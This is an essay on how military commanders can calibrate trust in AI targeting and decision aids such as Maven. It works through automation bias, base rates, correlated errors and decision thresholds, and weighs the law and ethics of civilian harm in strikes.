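# Trust, distrust and ethical competence in military commanders who use AI

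## AI decision aids in command, and the words for trusting them

An AI decision aid is software that uses AI to detect, assess, predict or recommend, and leaves the decision to a person. Military writers often call these aids "AI decision support systems". They differ from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own. Armed forces use them to search imagery, combine intelligence reports, rank possible targets and draft plans. The commander is the officer who has the authority to make the decision and is responsible for it. An operator, usually someone more junior, runs the software.

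Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, and that AI could do hours or days of work in seconds. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* (2026), a study from a research centre at Georgetown University, opens with the remark. This speed leaves commanders with the hard task of judging how much an answer is worth when only other people and a machine have looked at the evidence.

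### From a satellite image to a decision

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed much of the current American method in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Its main tool is the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled platform that Palantir builds for the US military to combine intelligence and manage targets. Chabrier-Montijo (2023), in *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, describes the sequence from the perspective of a targeting officer in the corps.

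Suppose an enemy unit has parked a towed gun at the edge of a wood. A satellite takes an optical or radar image of the area, and a computer-vision model that recognises classes of military equipment searches the image and marks the gun. The mark appears immediately on a map that the whole staff can open, including the image analysts and the field artillery intelligence officer. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the mark as a yellow box around the object. An analyst accepts or rejects the mark, and these decisions also help improve the model.

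The staff then check the gun against three documents that the commander approved beforehand: a list of the targets most worth hitting, standards for how good the information about a target must be, and a table that matches kinds of target to kinds of attack. If the gun passes, the staff add it to a digital board of targets in order of priority, and the target then goes to the firing unit's fire-control software. After the strike, analysts examine the damage.

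In a routine case like this one, the commander may never see the gun. The decision came earlier, with the approval of the three documents, and the staff apply it. Some targets need a separate review for sensitivity, which the corps completed within two hours in a January 2023 exercise. Planning for a larger campaign puts more people between the image and the order. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) reports the journalist Shashank Joshi's description of the steps. The commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and lists of places, such as schools, that nobody may strike. A specialist matches targets to munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders. In this process, the commander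 receives a set of options with legal advice rather than the yellow box.

Two people looking at the same target may see different evidence. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the corps developed Maven, found that the system changes its display according to the user's role and security clearance. The screen can also be very small. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan) reports trials in which a soldier approved targeting information and passed it on through a phone or tablet link. A commander at the end of such a chain relies on both the model and the analyst, who may not have opened the image.

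### Four kinds of aid

Decision aids produce four kinds of output, and each kind can be wrong in its own way.

Detection aids find objects in images and video because there is too much for people to watch. The chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* repeats 2025 defence ministry figures that Ukraine's Avengers system could identify about 70% of enemy equipment in video streams and pick out an individual object in 2.2 seconds. The 70% measures how much of the enemy equipment in view the system finds. A commander also needs to know how often it marks things that are not enemy equipment, which this figure does not measure.

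Fusion aids combine many feeds into one picture. CSIS, citing the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project behind Maven, recalled that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Errors are harder to spot in a fused picture than in a photograph because an old record can look the same as a new one on the map. Defense One's account of the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, describes a database entry that was apparently out of date.

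Recommendation aids propose targets or priorities, or rank ways to strike. Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems recommend targets. Maven can rank the available aircraft or batteries for a strike by criteria such as time to strike, distance and fuel, which are CSIS's examples. Such a ranking can mislead even when every fact in it is correct. If the commander also wants enough of a certain missile left for next week, somebody has to check whether the ranking accounts for that.

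The fourth kind uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to write assessments and plans. Accounts of what these models do inside Maven differ. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that they can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action. Defense One, again drawing on Joshi, reports that Anthropic's model Claude had a smaller role, helping to synchronise other modules but not recommending targets itself. Both roles carry the risk, described in CSET's April 2025 report on the limits of decision aids, that a language model will present incorrect information with confidence and fabricate justifications for it. An analyst can check a doubtful yellow box against the image, but has no similar way to check a paragraph about what the enemy intends to do next.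 CSET counts the enemy's intentions among the questions nobody can answer with certainty.

These kinds of aid also build on one another. A written plan draws on a fused picture, which draws on detections, so a mistake in detection can end up in the plan, where it is more polished in its wording. *Trusting machine intelligence* (Mayer, 2023) divides military AI into data analysis, autonomous systems and decision support, and makes a similar point about trust. When people rely on AI for operational decisions, they add another layer to the trust they have already placed in its processing of sensor data. Mayer thinks misjudged trust could have the greatest consequences in decision support.

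### What is in use in late 2026

Maven is the largest publicly documented example. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in surveillance footage. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg issued a memorandum on 9 March 2026 making Maven a program of record, a formal acquisition programme with its own place in the budget, and gave the transition a deadline of the end of September. By the time of the memorandum, every US combatant command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

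Use of Maven has grown with the war in Iran. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 in September. At the same conference, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. In October the Marine Corps told units at all levels to give authorised personnel their own accounts (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Probasco found that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the Scarlet Dragon exercises matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. These are all measures of speed and scale. The officials did not say how often Maven's marks and rankings were wrong, which a commander would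 want to know when deciding whether to rely on it.

Ukraine's Delta does a similar job. *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes it as combining situational awareness, intelligence, planning and the management of combat missions. It runs on soldiers' phones, tablets and laptops, according to the Ukrainian government site Digital State. Avengers feeds detections into Delta's video module. In November 2026 Germany signed a letter of intent to use and develop the system, without access to Ukraine's operational data.

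Most of the public debate about AI decision aids concerns targeting, but staffs also do other work that involves a lot of scattered data. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* examines how AI might help with two such tasks, resupplying artillery units with ammunition and managing the 72-hour cycle for planning air sorties. In both, CSET found that the main obstacle was access to data, much of which individual units keep in their own slides and spreadsheets.

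### Trust, distrust and reliance

From here on, trust means a person's attitude that a system will serve the goal at hand when the outcome is uncertain. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, define it in nearly the same way, as confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to accomplish defined tasks. Uncertainty is essential to trust because someone who has already checked a system's answer doesn't need to trust the system.

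Distrust is an expectation that a system will fail at the task. It is more than an absence of trust, because an officer who has never seen Maven neither trusts nor distrusts it. Reliance means acting on a system's output, whatever one's attitude to it.

A commander's trust in an aid can differ from her reliance on it. Imagine a brigade commander who must get her troops across a river before dawn. A detection aid shows the far bank as empty. She distrusts it because its developers trained it on summer imagery and snow has fallen, but the weather has grounded her drones and more people would die if she waited than if she crossed. She relies on the aid despite her distrust and crosses, with artillery ready in case it is wrong. A week later, in clear weather, the same aid marks a rocket launcher beside a block of flats. She trusts the mark because she has seen the aid work well in such conditions,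 but she waits for a human observer instead of relying on it, because her orders require one to confirm any target near housing.

Researchers who measure trust face the same gap. Konaev and colleagues describe two methods, asking people how far they trust a system and observing whether they take its advice. In the river crossing example, trust would score low on a questionnaire and high on a test of behaviour.

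Trustworthiness is the set of a system's properties that justify relying on it for a given task and setting. Calibrated trust matches how well the system performs that task under current conditions, which can change quickly. Soldiers in the XVIII Airborne Corps showed calibrated trust when, as they told Probasco's team, they noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather shifted and went back to the developers to improve it. Konaev and colleagues write that people with too little trust lose time by leaving a capable system unused, while people with too much rely on a system that is limited or untested.

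Trust also comes from sources that have little to do with a system's performance. Konaev and colleagues distinguish dispositional trust, a person's general tendency to trust automation, from trust that depends on the situation and trust learned from experience. They cite a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70% of respondents in China said they trusted AI, against 25% in the United States. A difference that large is unlikely to reflect knowledge of how any particular system performs.

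### Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

Some philosophers and computer scientists object to using the word "trust" for AI at all. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a study for the British defence institute RUSI, reports the dispute. On the traditional view, to trust someone is to believe in that person's goodwill as well as competence, which is why broken trust is a betrayal. A climber whose rope snaps may be angry with the manufacturer, but it would make no sense to resent the rope. The objectors argue that current AI systems have no intentions or moral agency, so people can only rely on them. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whom the study cites, goes further and argues that there is no need to trust an AI, because engineers can build it for accountability and the public can hold humans to account for its failures. The distinction matters in practice for a commander,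 because talk of trusting a machine as one trusts a good sergeant suggests that the machine could carry some of the blame.

The best reply is that "reliance" doesn't describe a person's attitude to the system. Two officers can act on the same recommendation, one at ease and the other expecting trouble, and only the second will have artillery ready. We need a word for this difference in attitude, and people already use "trust". Balis and O'Neill use it this way too, and argue that positive expectations of a system's behaviour may be enough for trust, without any belief about its motives. They add that as AI matures, trust is likely to extend to the people who supply the system, who do have motives.

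The objectors seem right about blame, though the defenders also seem right that a word is needed. The definition above leaves out motives, following Balis and O'Neill. It applies to language models too, although it is easier to imagine goodwill in a model that writes polite sentences and gives reasons.

### How reliance goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. The XVIII Airborne Corps runs an exercise called "1,000 Decisions an hour", which puts analysts under stress by injecting thousands of detections. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. An analyst who starts accepting detections without opening the images shows automation bias, even if every detection happens to be right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people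 made more automation bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice that is better than one's own judgement. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead. The example is imperfect because one rejection under stress does not establish a tendency. Aversion is also not simply the opposite of automation bias. Strong automation bias rules out aversion to the same system, as Kahn and colleagues point out, but people without the bias may still be willing to take good advice.

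Two further terms describe individual mistakes. A commission error is following wrong advice from a machine. For example, the model marks a piece of farm machinery as a towed gun, the analyst accepts the mark, and a battery fires on the machinery. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. If Avengers finds about 70% of the equipment in a video stream, an operator who looks only at its marks will miss the rest, and a convoy may encounter a tank that was visible on the screen.

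A single error of either sort does not prove automation bias. An aid that is right 95 times in 100 will sometimes mislead a commander who relies on it only as much as its accuracy warrants. A commander whose trust is perfectly calibrated can still give an order that is morally wrong, so commanders also need ethical competence, the ability to notice what is morally at stake, judge it, act on that judgement and answer for it.

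## Calculating when to act on an AI recommendation

A commander who receives a recommendation from an AI decision aid can act on it, check it first or set it aside. The best choice depends on how likely the recommendation is to be right and how bad each mistake would be. Doctors face the same choice when a diagnosis is uncertain, and commanders can use the doctors' method of calculation when an AI flags a target, though with some difficulties.

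### The threshold for acting

Suppose a detection aid flags a building as an enemy command post and there is no time to check. Let p be the chance that the flag is right. If the commander strikes and the flag is wrong, she kills civilians or destroys their homes. Call this harm H. If she holds fire and the flag is right, the command post goes on directing attacks against her troops. Call this harm G. The strike is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected harm is (1 − p) × H. The expected harm of holding fire is p × G. Striking does less expected harm only if

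p × G > (1 − p) × H,

which is the same as

p > H / (G + H).

The fraction on the right is the threshold. It is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, 80% if a wrongful strike is four times as bad as wrongly holding fire, and 95% if it is 19 times as bad. The commander doesn't need a unit of harm, because the threshold depends only on how many times worse one mistake is than the other. She does have to judge that ratio, and officers who judge it differently can disagree about the strike even when they agree on the evidence. The rule covers only whether the target is what it seems, so harm to people near a genuine command post needs a separate judgement.

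Two physicians, Pauker and Kassirer, introduced this threshold to medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, a 2023 review by de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, gives the full formula and reports that clinicians' instincts depart from it. In two surveys, health workers put their thresholds for treating tuberculosis at 25% and 52.5%, while thresholds calculated from the harms were between 2% and 12%. One explanation in the review is that clinicians give more weight to a death they cause than to one they fail to prevent. Some philosophers think soldiers should reason this way, though it may be a mistake in medicine.

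Military lawyers have a version of the rule. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, multiply the value of an attack's desired effect by the chance of achieving it, and compare the result with the harm to civilians multiplied by the chance of that harm. They divide the chance of success into the chances that the target is correctly identified, that the attack destroys it, and that its destruction has the intended effect. The last is easy to overlook. If the enemy has a good chance of replacing a dead leader within a day, killing the right man achieves less, so G shrinks and the threshold rises. Halving G in the 19-to-1 case raises the threshold from 95% to 97%. Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying their formulae mechanically, since no one can measure the value of an effect precisely.

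### What one flag is worth

In one example, an area contains 20,000 objects, of which 1,000 are military. The detector flags 95% of the military objects and mistakenly flags 5% of the other 19,000. That makes 950 correct flags and 950 wrong ones, so the probability p that a flag is correct is 50%. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise that the detector classifies 95% of objects correctly, but if a commander struck every flagged object, half the objects struck would be civilian.

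The cause is the base rate, the share of cases in which something is true before any test is applied. Here, 5% of the objects are military, so civilian objects outnumber them by 19 to 1. Wrongly flagging a small share of the civilian objects therefore produces as many flags as correctly flagging most of the military ones.

People often neglect base rates, meaning how common a condition is in the first place. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) cite a well-known example of a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive once have it, yet even physicians often put the figure at 80%. In the researchers' own experiment, 46 people diagnosed colds, influenza and dengue fever with the help of an AI aid. When the aid's training data contained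 far too many dengue cases, participants became worse at telling when to rely on it, and its bias and their neglect of base rates reinforced each other. The participants were lay people working online, so the result is only suggestive for trained staff, but a military detector can have the same fault if tanks are overrepresented in its training images.

A p near 50% is plausible. In 2019 Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI* reported that Project Maven's former director had admitted that early versions were right a little more than half the time. An American general, Richard Ross Coffman, suggested in the same article that any information a machine gives a commander should come with a "confidence factor". This would help if the number were p, but showing the detector's 95% instead would make the problem worse.

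### Independent and shared sources

Suppose the commander has a second source, such as a drone crew who look at each flagged object without knowing why the detector flagged it. The crew confirm 90% of the right flags and 10% of the wrong ones. They therefore confirm 855 right flags and 95 wrong ones, so p for a confirmed flag rises from 50% to 90%. If they do not confirm a flag, p falls to 10%.

If a wrongful strike is 19 times as bad as wrongly holding fire, the commander should strike only when the AI's recommendation to do so is at least 95% likely to be correct. At 90%, she should hold fire. This result conflicts with a common way of measuring reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, describes under-reliance as rejecting correct advice and over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice. By that standard, the commander under-relies in nine cases out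 of ten, even though she followed the rule. Counting right and wrong answers treats the two mistakes as equally bad, so it is poorly suited to decisions about strikes.

A third source, independent of the other two and just as accurate, would leave about 770 right flags and 10 wrong ones. That would raise p to 98.8%, above the threshold. Independent pieces of evidence can be strong together even when each is weak. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A positive finding from the doctor or the AI alone means only a 6.5% chance of disease, but positive findings from both raise it to 83.1%.

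This reasoning holds only if the sources make their mistakes independently. Suppose the aid flagged these objects because an old database lists them as military, and the second source is a target folder compiled from the same database. The folder confirms all 950 right flags and all 950 wrong ones, so p stays at 50% and the officer learns nothing from the agreement. A confirmation raises p only if a right flag is more likely to get it than a wrong one, and here an outdated entry, like the one apparently behind the strike at Minab, is as likely to be confirmed as a current one.

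Partial overlap also makes confirmation less reliable. If the second source shares the old database's error for only a fifth of the wrong flags and is otherwise as good as the drone crew, p after confirmation is 76%. An officer who assumes the sources are independent will believe it is 90%. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. In their mathematical model, a person who makes it can make worse decisions with a weak AI aid than with no aid, because she counts the shared evidence twice. Better AI does not necessarily solve the problem. If the aid improves by drawing more from the same pool of evidence, the share of its evidence that the user already knows stays about the same.

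Decision aids that fuse several sources make it hard to see when a check reuses evidence behind the recommendation. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes a hypothetical aid that combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into one ranked target list. An analyst who checks an entry against the satellite image is using evidence that the ranking already includes. Wolf's *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (2025) distinguishes between looking again at the system's data to judge whether the result seems plausible and applying a feature the system has not used. Looking again can catch a misread image, but only applying an unused feature brings in new evidence.

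Asking a second language model is a doubtful check, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors were strongly correlated (0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match). In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because models that got a question wrong mostly chose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors. None of these tests involved military questions, but a staff officer who asks two chatbots what the enemy intends should not treat their agreement as two independent opinions.

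### When a check is worth its delay

A check takes time, and during that time the enemy may move or attack. Call the harm of the delay D. Let s be the share of right flags that a check confirms and f the share of wrong flags. A commander who would otherwise hold fire gains from a check because it lets her strike some real targets, and she loses when it wrongly confirms a civilian object. The check is worth its delay if

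p × s × G − (1 − p) × f × H > D.

For the drone crew, s is 90% and f is 10%. If p is 50% for a flag and a wrongful strike is four times as bad as wrongly holding fire, the left side is 0.45G − 0.20G, or 0.25G. The commander should wait for the crew if the delay would do less than a quarter of the harm of leaving the command post alone.

With harms at 19 to 1, the left side is negative. The crew's confirmation would raise p only to 90%, so the commander would hold fire whatever they reported, and waiting for them would be pointless. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), a study of when AI agents should verify stored information before acting, proves that a check has no value if no result would change the decision. Two independent checks, however, would together confirm 81% of right flags and 1% of wrong ones, raising the left side to 0.31G. A staff that considered separately whether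 each check could justify a strike would order neither and miss the value of using both.

Before ordering a check, an officer should ask what she would do if it came back positive and if it came back negative. If she would do the same thing either way, she can decide now, unless the check is one step in a longer series.

The same algebra gives a range of p within which checking makes sense. Pauker and Kassirer added this range to their model in 1980, which gave the doctor three options. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* lists them as excluding the disease, investigating further or treating at once. For a single check by the drone crew with harms at 19 to 1, the range runs from 68% to 99.4%, and any delay narrows it at both ends. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for language model output. If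 an automatic score is calibrated, meaning that answers with a score of 70% are right 70% of the time, the best policy is to reject answers below one threshold, accept those above another and run a more resource-intensive check on those in between.

Their proof assumes that the check is always right, but drone crews make mistakes. It still points to a second quality that a commander should want in a score, which Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness. A score is sharper the more often it comes close to 0 or 100%. A detector that attached "50%" to all 1,900 flags would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the staff choose which to check. A sharp and calibrated score lets them spend their time on the doubtful cases.

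### A recommendation with little at stake

Suppose the aid recommends sending a truckload of shells to an artillery battery that it predicts will run short, and p is again 50%. Now H is the harm of a wasted trip and G is the harm of a battery without ammunition. If G is ten times H, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, so the commander should send the truck, even though the same 50% ruled out a strike. Here too, a check as good as the drone crew's would not change the decision, because even a negative result would leave p at 10%, still above the threshold.

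The decision is also easy to reverse. The driver can turn round if the battery reports full stocks, so the officer can test the recommendation by acting on it, with little harm if it is wrong. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* makes a similar point about fire alarms. Most are false, but leaving the building is a small inconvenience compared with ignoring a real one. If the only road is under fire, however, or the truck is the last one available, a wasted trip is no longer a small harm and the officer has to work out the threshold again.

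### When nobody knows p

The example assumed exact rates, which a commander rarely has. The base rate is often the least certain, because the detector is used partly to count the enemy's military objects. The table changes only the share of the 20,000 objects that are military and keeps the same detector and drone crew.

| Military share | Right flags | Wrong flags | p after a flag | p after the crew confirm it |
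|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 190 | 990 | 16% | 63% |
| 5% | 950 | 950 | 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 3,800 | 800 | 83% | 98% |

The base rate also changes during a campaign. Once a force has destroyed 800 of the 1,000 military objects, the remaining ones make up about 1% of the total. The probability that a flagged object is military then falls from 50% in the first week to about 16%, though the screen may look the same.

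The detector's own rates may not hold either. CSET warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data, and that data about combat is scarce. One remedy is to have people verify a sample of the aid's output in the new setting and estimate its error rates from that. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) does this with pilot data that both an AI and humans have assessed. The algorithm that Kiyani and colleagues built samples continually. It sends a small random share of the answers it would otherwise accept or reject to a resource-intensive check, and adjusts its thresholds when the results come back. A staff could do the same with flags, because without such a sample nobody would discover that confident flags had started to go wrong.

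Deception is harder to handle because the enemy chooses which objects the system gets wrong. Suppose the enemy places military radio transmitters in 500 of the 19,000 civilian objects, and the detector and the drone crew both mistake all 500 for real targets. There are now 1,400 wrong flags, and p is 40% after a flag and 62% after confirmation. The commander, working from last month's rates, still believes that p after confirmation is 90%. A good deception fools several sensors at once, so their errors are no longer independent and a second source adds less information. An article in Small Wars Journal (2025) argues that targeting systems should have to pass tests with spoofed and degraded sensors before they leave controlled testing. A commander could learn from such tests how far p can fall, but not whether the enemy is deceiving the system today.

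Because p is so uncertain, a single figure is misleading and a range is more useful. If p could be anywhere from 16% to 83%, the truck should go and the strike should not go ahead, and a more precise estimate within that range would not change either decision. If the range includes the threshold, the commander has a reason to check. If she cannot check, the calculation alone is not enough to determine what she should do.

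An officer may also weigh the wrong harms, such as blame to herself. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who should follow an AI whenever it is more likely to be right than she is. If her employer can see her relying on it and rates her lower for it, she will ignore some advice that would have improved her work, and if the employer rewards reliance, she will follow some advice that makes her work worse. A commander who expects more blame for overruling the machine than for a wrongful strike may likewise use a threshold far from H / (G + H).

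### Whether harm to civilians is a cost to trade

Even with perfect numbers, the threshold rule can permit attacks that most people would reject. If a command post were dangerous enough to make G 20 times H, the threshold would fall to 4.8%, below the example's base rate of 5%. The rule would then allow the commander to fire at an object picked at random from the 20,000, knowing that it was almost certainly civilian.

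In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) objects that if the required certainty depends only on a balance of military and humanitarian considerations, soldiers may deliberately kill people who are probably civilians. Haque argues that killing is morally worse than letting die, and that a soldier may not attack without a reasonable belief that the person is a combatant. Above this minimum, the required certainty varies with the harm an error would cause, but wrongful killing still carries extra weight. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), a reply to Haque, replaces reasonable belief with a lower standard, a preponderance of the evidence, and rejects the extra weight above it as double-counting. Under this standard the target must be more likely than not to be a combatant, so a single flag at 50% is not enough.

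Schmitt and Schauss disagree with Haque because they think such philosophical principles come from outside the law and that a more valuable target justifies more uncertainty. Haque seems clearly right about the blindly chosen object, and the simplest fix is to set a minimum for p. The commander then needs p to exceed both the minimum and the threshold. The threshold is stricter when the harms are 19 to 1 against striking, but when G is very large, the minimum protects people whom the threshold alone would not.

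Treating H as fixed also raises a difficulty. Lazar (2017), a philosopher who works on the ethics of risk, argues that harming an innocent person is worse the more likely the action was to do so. If so, H is greater for a strike at 60% than for one at 95%, even when the victims and their injuries are the same. The formula would then need a different H for each p, and weak evidence would count against a strike twice, by lowering p and by raising H.

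Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, argues that over-reliance on computational models could displace the contextual judgement that lawful decisions about civilian harm require, and make such harm seem normal. The natural reply is that the calculation determines only how certain a commander can be, while law and ethics determine how much certainty is required, including through the legal presumption that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian.

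This reply works for one half of the method, the count of right and wrong flags. The 950 right flags and 950 wrong ones stay the same whatever anyone believes about killing and letting die, and an officer who demands reasonable belief needs that count as much as one who balances harms. The reply works less well for the required certainty, H / (G + H), because that fraction expresses a moral judgement. Few people would object to using it for a truckload of shells. For a strike, the commander can keep the count and take the required certainty from law and ethics instead. Even then, if she strikes every object that two independent sources have confirmed, about 10 of the 779 will be civilian.

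## What a commander can learn about a system before relying on it

During an early Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2020, Lieutenant General Michael Kurilla, then commander of the XVIII Airborne Corps, asked, "How do I trust this system?" *Trusting AI* (Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues, 2023), a US Army War College study of the exercises, recounts the question at the start. The threshold rule makes it more precise, because a commander who applies the rule needs p, the chance that a recommendation is right. She has to estimate p from the system's purpose and data, its tests, the scores and explanations on the screen, and its record in her theatre. Any of these can mislead her even when it is accurate.

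### Moving a system to a new theatre

*AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) offers commanders a three-part framework: scope, data and human-machine interaction. Suppose a corps has used a detection aid for a year in a desert, where it found armoured vehicles well. The corps now moves in winter to a northern theatre with forests and snow. Its staff have also added a language model that summarises reports and forecasts the enemy's next move.

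To check scope, the commander asks what the developers built and tested the system to do. Pfaff and colleagues discuss a case much like the desert detector. They expect a classifier trained only on tanks in the desert to misjudge a tank partly covered in snow. Probasco and colleagues compare satellite images of floods in Houston, in Orenburg in Russia and in Liers in Germany. The landscapes differ so much that a model trained on Houston might not find flooded buildings in the other two. Operators cannot always see performance falling. If the detector misses tanks under snow, the map stays empty, just as it would if there were no tanks.

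The forecast deserves more suspicion than the detector in either theatre. Probasco and colleagues would accept predictions that rest on well-understood physics, such as where a ballistic missile will land. But even the weather, which follows known laws and has long been measured, is reliably predictable only about a week ahead. Human decisions are harder to observe and follow no such laws. Some uncertainty will also remain however much data the staff collect, just as thousands of tosses can establish that a coin is fair without helping anyone predict the next toss.

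A system's scope also includes its intended users. A model that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer may be unsuitable for a general, who lacks the background to notice a missing indicator or an invented fact. A chat window makes it easy for people to use a tool that wasn't designed for them, because it accepts any question from anyone.

The commander asks how people collected the data, how often they update them and what might be missing. In the new theatre, one drone unit with good communications may supply most of the images. The map will then show many enemy vehicles where the drones fly and few elsewhere. An enemy who is good at hiding will look weak. The training images will lack rare equipment because the enemy conceals it. Simulated images could fill some of these gaps for the detector, since engineers can compare a simulated tank with a real one. Probasco and colleagues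 are much more doubtful about simulating social decisions, so simulated data would do little to improve the forecast. Where observations are very scarce, they rate traditional intelligence analysis above AI.

The last part, human-machine interaction, treats the operator and the machine as a single system. The corps's operators have spent a year with a detector that was usually right, and they will bring the habit of accepting its marks to a place where it is right less often. Headquarters may also have cut its image analysts because the aid did so well in the desert. Probasco and colleagues warn against assuming that a fast tool needs fewer people. They cite the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System as a better model. This gun can fire automatically at incoming threats, but crews enable the automatic setting only under strict conditions.

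The framework includes five recommendations. Commanders should authorise an aid for a particular time, place and purpose, and be ready to withdraw it. They should train and qualify operators, with examinations for those involved in lethal operations. Units should be certified regularly, appoint an officer for responsible AI, and record the system's faults and their own mistakes. For the corps in the example, the desert authorisation should lapse on arrival, and the staff should test the detector on local images before the commander renews it.

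The framework is more useful for comparing the parts of a system than for judging the whole, because it has no pass mark and almost any system used in war would raise several of its warnings. Here it suggests that retraining on local images could fix the detector, while the forecast has problems that no retraining will remove. A commander may also struggle to answer its questions, because the vendor holds much of the information. Probasco and colleagues lacked exact information about the inner workings of the systems they surveyed, and they expect some commanders to be in the same position.

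### Tests and the record in theatre

A test score shows how a system performed on the cases in the test. The commander needs to know who chose those cases, what season they came from, and whether anyone in them was trying to hide. Planning models may have no useful score. According to Probasco and colleagues, research has found that few tactical or operational models, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated.

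The system's record in the commander's own theatre is more relevant, but it is often short. Suppose the detector's first 20 flags in the snow are all right. A detector that is right only 90% of the time would still have a run like this about one time in eight. The first 59 flags would all have to be right before she could be 95% confident that the detector is right more than 95% of the time.

The record is also selective. Analysts examine the damage after a strike, so they learn whether the detector had flagged a real target. Nobody checks the woods where it marked nothing, so a target it missed enters the record only if a patrol runs into it.

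Software also changes faster than most military equipment. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, write that the XVIII Airborne Corps's first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well. By 2022 the system was central to the corps's targeting. An officer who still judged Maven by the first experiment would have trusted it too little. A good record can also go out of date. Pfaff and colleagues sensibly advise staffs to keep collecting new examples and retraining the model, but each retraining produces a somewhat different model from the one that produced the record. A staff can test each new version before use by running it on a fixed set of local images with known answers.

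### What a confidence score means

Many aids attach a score to each mark. A commander who sees "90%" will want to read it as p, the probability that the mark is right, but she can do so only if the score is calibrated, meaning that nine in ten marks with that score are right. As an invented example, suppose the staff check 600 marks in the new theatre and get these results.

| Score on the screen | Marks checked | Right | Share right |
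|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| 75% | 200 | 130 | 65% |
| 90% | 200 | 140 | 70% |

A commander would expect 20 errors among the 200 marks scored at 90%, but there are 60, so only 70% of those marks are correct. If a wrongful strike is four times as bad as wrongly holding fire, a strike is justified only when the chance that the mark is correct is above 80%. A commander who has seen the table will therefore hold fire in cases where taking the score at face value would lead to a strike.

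The score is still useful because marks with higher scores are right more often. The staff could also correct it by reading 90% as 70%, but 70% is an average across different conditions. Perhaps 100 of the marks scored at 90% were in the open and 90 of those were right, while the other 100 were under trees and 50 were right. The commander should then read 90% as 50% for a mark under trees. A correction measured when there was snow on the ground may also be wrong once the snow has melted.

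Even a calibrated confidence score may cover less than the commander needs to know. A detector's score of 90% refers only to whether an object in an image looks like a towed gun. The commander also needs to know whether the gun is a dummy and whether the enemy has moved it since the satellite passed.

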